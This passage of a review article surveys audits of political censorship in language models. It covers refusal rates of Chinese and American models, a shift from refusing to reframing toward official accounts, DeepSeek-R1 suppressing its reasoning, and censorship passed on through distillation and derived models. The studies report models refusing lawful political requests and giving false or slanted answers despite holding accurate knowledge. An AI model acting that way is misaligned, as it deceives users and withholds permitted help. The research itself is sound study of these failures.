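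Spreading state media through the web gives a government more reach than an approved corpus would, because other people copy the wording, and foreign developers supply the rest of the corpus and pay for the training. But the government has less control over the result, because it cannot decide how often a developer repeats state media text or what post-training the model receives, and it cannot delete most criticism published abroad. The difference between Chinese and English answers is what one would expect if censorship mainly affects text in the country's own language.

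Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but that governments now have more reason to seek it. Developers could use the five-word method to find and remove copied state text, which would eliminate less than 2 percent of their Chinese documents if their corpus resembles CulturaX. This would not supply the criticism that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write. Developers would have to add that from elsewhere, such as Chinese writing published abroad or translations.

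They could also translate every question into English before the model answers it. Answers would then differ less between languages, but the state text would still be in the corpus, and researchers would lose their main way of detecting its influence.

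## Audits of deployed models on political questions

Waight and colleagues compared how favorable models' answers were to a government, which is possible only when a model answers. Many Chinese models often refuse political questions. Researchers study these refusals with audits, putting the same questions to many finished models and comparing the results. Outsiders can audit a model even if its developer keeps the training corpus secret, but without the corpus they can only infer why the model answered as it did.

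### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four models built in China and five built in the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had kept people from discussing on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

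In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

DeepSeek's answers missed the main facts entirely about 22 percent of the time, and BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's did so 8 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another described China's internet policy without mentioning that the government blocks foreign sites. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that a model can also make things up about subjects when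 it has seen little text on them.

Thirty of the questions were about less sensitive subjects, on which Baidu's censored search engine still returned information. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and their answers were about as long as those of the American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or if their developers were serving customers with different tastes, the models would probably have done worse on these questions too.

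### Why censored text cannot explain the refusals alone

Pan and Xu asked the questions in both Chinese and English, except that they tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the censored Chinese web were the main cause of refusals, Chinese models should have refused far less in English, because China's censors have little control over English pages. The American models had also learned from the Chinese web, which is full of state media and lacks what censors have removed, yet they almost never refused in Chinese.

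This leaves the developers' own choices, which they could have made at several stages. A developer could filter its corpus in every language, leaving the model with gaps in English too. But a model that lacks knowledge tends to give a vague or invented answer, while a model normally learns to apologize in post-training, or a separate filter inserts the apology. The comparison of languages is therefore better evidence about refusals than about wrong answers.

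Pan and Xu quote a report from China's internet regulator on a 2025 enforcement campaign. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for its web crawler, while other companies improved the programs that block sensitive content. The reported changes therefore covered both the choice of text and the filtering of content. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's 2023 measures took effect. This timing is weaker evidence of the rules' influence, because ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may matter as much.

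### The same request set in another country

Most of the models that Pan and Xu tested date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

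| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four built in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four built in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to write one for Chinese cities. The model could do the task, so a lack of text about petitions can't explain the refusal.

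The refusals partly follow the priorities of China's social media censors, who earlier research found suppressed calls for collective action more than criticism. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organize people and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organize even when the purpose was to support a government. They also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticized a government, which is stricter than the censorship found in the earlier research. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four could reliably recognize criticism that involved no organizing, so mistaking criticism for a call to action does not explain those three models' refusals.

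Counting only refusals understates the effect in Chinese. The Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests made in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent of those made in English.

Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether the pattern comes from caution about regulation, from ordinary safety training that also affects political answers, or from the training corpus. They also counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so their figures combine the models' own refusals with external filtering.

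### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from an archive of censored articles. Four requests produced an error message and eight produced an empty reply, together 1.9 percent of the total. For another 72 subjects, or 11 percent, the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 harmless subjects.

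Counting words is a crude test, because an answer can discuss a subject without using the counted words, and repeating a word from the question requires no knowledge of the subject. The 1.9 percent is also not comparable with DeepSeek's 36 percent in Pan and Xu's audit, because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and empty replies as outright refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted short apologies.

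Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the downloadable version of R1, which runs without DeepSeek's filters. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning on all of them, giving a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3 percent of cases and refusing in the other 2.7 percent. Because the set contains only questions that R1 censored, these figures don't measure how common the censorship is.

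Developers probably trained the models deliberately to give stock answers of this kind. A model could learn the official position on Taiwan from web pages, but it is unlikely to learn from them to stop reasoning about Taiwan while still reasoning about other subjects.

A stock answer doesn't show whether the model also knows a different account, but there is better evidence that Alibaba's Qwen3 models do. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that these models often make false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so their training data must have included at least some accurate text.

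Models that recognize the same sensitive subject can also respond to it in very different ways. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One gave a factual answer, one repeated propaganda, one made things up and one changed the subject. In all four, internal activity differed between sensitive and harmless questions, as it did in a Microsoft model. Frank concludes that post-training mostly teaches a model what to do once it has recognized a subject, and leaves its knowledge in place.

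These audits mostly cover famous subjects, which many foreign pages discuss and which would be hard to remove from a large corpus. A developer might still have removed the few hundred pages that mention a local protest, and the audits are much weaker evidence about events like that.

### From refusing to reframing

Newer models may refuse less without becoming more open. In one model family that Frank tested, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's account.

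Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar change in models that can describe images. They tested nine open models, seven of them Chinese, on 200 images related to Chinese politics, and asked about some of the subjects in text alone. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether each answer advanced the official account. One answer that advanced it described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. The table shows the results for four generations of Qwen.

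| Model | Release | Refused | Advanced the official account | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Part of the increase could come from longer answers, which are more likely to contain a sentence that the judge would count. The models also differ slightly in size, and the last has a different design. Judging also introduces error. Claude identified fewer than half of the cases that a majority of human experts did, so the true rates may be higher. Frank found that AI judges instead reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did. Comparisons between models that share a judge are more reliable than any single percentage.

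China's rules give developers a reason to replace refusals with acceptable answers, since a model may refuse at most 5 percent of the permitted questions in the official test. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may not suspect that a fluent answer, such as a description of a parade, leaves anything out.

Reframing is also harder to trace to a stage of training, because a model could learn an official account either in post-training or from state media in its pretraining corpus.

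### How language and origin combine

Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered much more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues found that models built outside China are more favorable to its government in Chinese than in English, which makes language look important. Yang and colleagues estimated both effects at once with the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + γZ + δO + τ

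where p is the probability that an answer advances the official account. Z is 1 for a question in Chinese and 0 for one in English, and O is 1 for a model built in China and 0 for any other. α sets the starting level, τ depends on the type of task, and γ and δ measure the effects of language and origin. Asking in Chinese multiplied the odds, p/(1 − p), by 3.67, and the effect was roughly the same for models from China and elsewhere.

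Chinese models advanced the official account in 18.7 percent of answers in Chinese and 7.1 percent in English. Non-Chinese models did so in 6.4 percent of answers in Chinese and 1.6 percent in English. A non-Chinese model asked in Chinese was therefore about as likely to advance the official account as a Chinese model asked in English.

Refusals followed a different pattern and were slightly less common in Chinese than in English. Whether a model refuses depends mainly on who built it, while the slant of its answers also depends on the language. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement. American models can pick up a slant from the Chinese web, but their developers have no reason to train them to refuse questions about Tiananmen. Chinese models can have both the slant and the refusals.

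The estimate for a model's country of origin is less certain than the one for language. Depending on the judge, Chinese models advanced the official account between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the others. Only two of the nine models came from outside China, and both were released in September 2024. Those two gave the official account in 4.0 percent of their answers. Qwen2-VL, a Chinese model released a month earlier, did so in 4.8 percent, so some of the gap may reflect the age of the models.

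In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) built a classifier that is 91 percent accurate at distinguishing Chinese text that has passed through censorship from text that has not. They used it to look for traces of censored text in models' answers, comparing responses in simplified characters, the standard on the mainland, with responses in traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Every model they tested, including Western ones, showed signs of what they call censorship bias. The models' shared source of Chinese text is a more likely cause than post-training, which presumably differed between companies. However, the classifier could be responding partly to regional differences in vocabulary.

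American models refuse some political requests, as the experiment with place names showed. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused an average of 34 percent of requests for political criticism of targets in countries that restrict speech, and 14 percent for targets in freer countries. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws do not apply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and wrote all five criticizing Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

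In some cases, laws against insulting a king appeared in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model. A model may have learned about such laws from its corpus and refused because post-training had taught it in general not to help with illegal acts. If so, the refusal depended on both stages and could have occurred without any government requesting it.

### Models built on other models

Many companies start from an open model instead of pretraining their own. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four Japanese models based on Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. The 300 questions were all in Chinese and came from a test collection by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. Software searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal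 or a reservation.

One audit found refusals or reservations in 40.7 percent of the Chinese models' answers, 11.7 percent of the Japanese models' and 5.8 percent of Llama's. Two of the Japanese models never refused or expressed a reservation, while the other two did so for 11 and 35.7 percent of the questions. One of these two called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the other called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent.

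The developers of all four models had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone does not reliably remove Chinese positions. Ito and Takaguchi could not find out what the developers of the two unaffected models had done differently.

The refusal rates measure political control only roughly. Many of the questions ask for help with acts such as spreading false information, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons, and one Llama model refused 21.3 percent of them. The test also does not show what answers Japanese users would get asking in Japanese.

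A model can also acquire political restrictions by training on another model's answers, even when its original corpus did not produce them. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 through distillation, which trains another model on R1's output. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, cites evidence that R1's censorship carries over to such models. The 70-billion-parameter version is based on Llama, so Meta chose most of its training text. Yet *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that this version also sometimes stops reasoning at once and then refuses or gives an answer in line with official positions. Casademunt and colleagues found that it makes false statements less often than the original R1, possibly because Llama had no such censorship.

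Even after continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, most of a model's training text is still what the original developer chose. The Russian company Yandex introduced its Alice AI model in October 2025. According to Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), it built the model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. Alibaba had already trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so even 5 trillion more would be only about an eighth of the total. Alibaba therefore chose most of the text Alice AI was trained on, and Yandex also inherited any later training in the version it started from.

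Yandex reports no tests of Alice on political questions, so it is unclear whether the model kept any Chinese positions. It could in principle have both Chinese and Russian restrictions. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites a study by Noels and colleagues in which Chinese models tended to refuse questions about Chinese political figures, while the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused many about people born in Russia. Yandex trained its 2026 model from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens, so it could choose all the training text itself.

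### What an audit cannot settle

If a model never mentions an event, however often it is asked, researchers can't tell from its answers whether it never learned about the event or learned not to mention it. Only an occasional correct answer would rule out complete ignorance, and thorough post-training might prevent even that.

The cause of a slanted answer is equally hard to establish. Yang and colleagues argue that the change across Qwen generations points to post-training, because the models became more capable while their answers moved toward the official account. But Alibaba presumably changed its corpus between generations too, and the audit cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of post-training.

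Lin suggests comparing a model's behavior with and without post-training while keeping the external filters the same. Researchers can do this when a developer releases both the pretrained and finished models. If the pretrained model already favors the official account, the slant comes from the corpus; otherwise, it arose after pretraining. For closed models, only the developer can make this comparison.

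Researchers cannot tell even from a pretrained model whether its developer removed critical pages or the web contained few of them. They would need to compare the corpus from before and after filtering, and few developers publish even the filtered version.
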